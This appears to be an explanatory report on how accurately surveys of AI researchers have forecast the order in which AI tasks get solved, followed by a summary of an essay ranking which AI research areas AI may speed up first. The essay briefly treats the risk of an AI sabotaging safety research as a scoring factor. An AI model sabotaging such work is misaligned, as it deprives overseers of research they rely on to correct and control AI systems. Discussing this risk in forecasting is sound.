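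For the full survey, the count below covers 31 tasks, leaving out the grouping of pictures of unfamiliar objects, and uses the combined dates from both forms of the question. The tasks fall into three groups: solved by February 2023 in Levermore's judgement, solved since then, and not yet solved. The count includes only pairs of tasks from different groups, because exact dates are often open to argument, and it excludes pairs with the same forecast.

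To count as solved since February 2023, a task needs a published result that clearly meets the survey's wording, including any comparison with people. Three tasks qualify: the history essay, the Putnam contest, and translating as well as a bilingual person with no training, which language models could do for the major languages by 2024. For another ten there is a case but not a clear one:

- telephone banking
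- reading aloud like a voice actor
- recognising an object after seeing one picture of it
- learning to translate speech from subtitled films
- writing a Top 40 song
- imitating a particular singer's songs
- winning a five-kilometre race on two legs
- playing an unfamiliar computer game as well as a novice
- working out the physical laws of a virtual world
- proving publishable theorems, where OpenAI's 722 manuscripts may already be enough.

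| Outcomes used | All 31 tasks | Without four video game tasks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | 131 of 196 pairs (67%) | 123 of 160 (77%) |
| October 2026, clear results only | 157 of 253 (62%) | 148 of 205 (72%) |
| October 2026, the ten disputed tasks also solved | 168 of 313 (54%) | 158 of 225 (70%) |

The researchers did better than chance, but their score has fallen as more results have come in. With all 32 tasks and the forecasts that Levermore scored, they ordered 105 of 162 pairs correctly for February 2023, or 65%, close to the 67% in the table.

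The last column leaves out *Angry Birds*, *StarCraft II* and two tasks on Atari games. The researchers expected these to be solved early, but three still lack a clear result, and scorers disagree about the fourth. The survey asked what laboratories *could* do, and by 2026 a leading laboratory could probably beat the best *StarCraft* players if it tried. DeepMind's program reached the top 0.2% of players in 2019, and the company then moved on to other work. So part of the apparent error may come from a change in what people chose to study. But leaving out tasks after seeing that their forecasts failed is bound to raise the score, so the last column overstates the researchers' accuracy.

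This scoring counts a wrongly ordered pair the same whether the two tasks were a month or thirty years apart. With a few dozen answers per task, forecasts of 8.0 and 8.2 years are practically the same. In the strict count for 2026, the researchers put 54 of the pairs at least ten years apart. They ordered 37 of these correctly, and all 17 mistakes involve the Putnam contest.

That also shows why 253 pairs are much less evidence than they seem. A single task solved unexpectedly early can reverse many pairs at once. The score also depends on the choice of tasks, so a survey with ten video games and one essay would have produced a different one.

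### Later surveys

A forecast that gets the pace of progress wrong can still get the order right if every task is early or late by the same amount. Levermore found that the forecasts had the overall pace about right, but that text and programming were ahead of them and games and robotics were behind. Most of the errors by 2023 were therefore specific to certain kinds of task.

Researchers' revised forecasts support the same conclusion. In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked 296 researchers about 18 of the same tasks (*Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, 2022). The forecasts for 13 of them moved earlier, including by 29 years for the Putnam and 25 years for the bestseller. A general expectation of faster progress could explain some of this, because halving every waiting time moves the most distant tasks by the most years. But it can't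 explain why the forecast date for *Angry Birds* became two years later.

The new survey asked when a task would be achieved in public, which requires more than feasibility, so some of the later dates may reflect the new wording. The dates also depend on the averaging method. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers using medians of the fitted curves, the date for writing a bestseller moved from 2049 to 2059.

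They also disagreed with Levermore about the Atari task, which Levermore counted as not achieved. They counted it as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark. Less than six months earlier, most of their respondents had given it an even chance of being achieved by 2024. Moving the task to the solved group changes the 2023 pair score by less than one percentage point.

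Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023 and asked again about all 32 tasks. Compared with a survey a year earlier, the forecasts moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. The average shift was one year earlier, with a standard deviation of two years, so the variation between tasks was larger than the average shift. That year, the first after ChatGPT appeared, researchers also brought forward their date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 13 years, to 2047.

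In the 2023 forecasts, researchers gave an even chance of a robot installing the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, AI proving publishable theorems within 22, and AI solving a famous unsolved mathematical problem within 27. The first two seem likely to happen in reverse order, with the theorems coming long before the wiring if OpenAI's manuscripts hold up.

Researchers answered the latest survey in the series in December 2024, and the results appeared in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the 1,580 respondents in the analysis again gave an earlier date, 2042, for machines that beat people at every task. They put the automation of every occupation at 2098. We can't infer the order of particular tasks from either date.

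The two forecasts are inconsistent. AI Impacts pointed out in 2016 that machines able to do every task better than people must already be able to do every job, so the jobs can't come 56 years after the tasks. Some researchers may have been thinking of when companies would replace their workers, though the 2016 and 2023 surveys included instructions not to. Whatever the reason, a group of experts can put two events in an impossible order when different members are asked about each.

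Experts also disagree widely about single tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems with a $1 million prize for each. A quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%.

Better forecasters may not remove all of this uncertainty, because some abilities appear suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of language models becoming much better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step. A forecaster could have predicted the average trend correctly and still missed which ability would come next.

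### Which research AI will speed up first

Some forecasters have tried to predict the order in which AI will speed up different areas of AI research. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, ranks ten areas by how readily AI could make them progress ten times as fast as today. Five are meant to make AI safer and five to make it more capable.

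The essay scores each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining its author's personal judgements with ratings from three AI models. The two factors with the most weight, at 2.5 each out of a total of 8.6, are how easily researchers can tell success from failure and how far a shortage of labour, rather than of computing power, limits the work. The others are the need for original insight (1.5), the length of the tasks (1.0), companies' incentives (0.5), the risk that an AI would sabotage the work (0.4) and the amount of data (0.2).

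Software that lets models use tools and carry out long tasks comes first, with a weighted average of 7.35, followed by more efficient training at 7.09. Alignment theory, the conceptual study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, comes last at 4.04. The capability areas average 6.45 and the safety areas 5.21.

The author warns that the conclusions are sensitive to the weights. Research on better algorithms for a model's initial training scores 5.37, well above alignment theory, but it needs enormous computing power. Raising the weight on labour shortage from 2.5 to 4 would put alignment theory slightly ahead. The broader ranking is more robust, and the author reports that it holds even when sabotage is left out.

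In the comments, one reader objected to the scores for task length, arguing that future models may do well at tasks that take hours but fail at those that take months. Researchers trying to improve such models would need to run slow experiments on very long tasks, whereas they could still study many safety questions with short tasks. The author replied that clear feedback was the main reason to expect capabilities to speed up first.

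Checking this forecast would require separate measurements of progress in each area, and people may change the order before it can be checked. The author urges safety researchers to build benchmarks and practice environments that show more clearly whether their work is succeeding, which would raise their areas' scores on one of the two most important factors.
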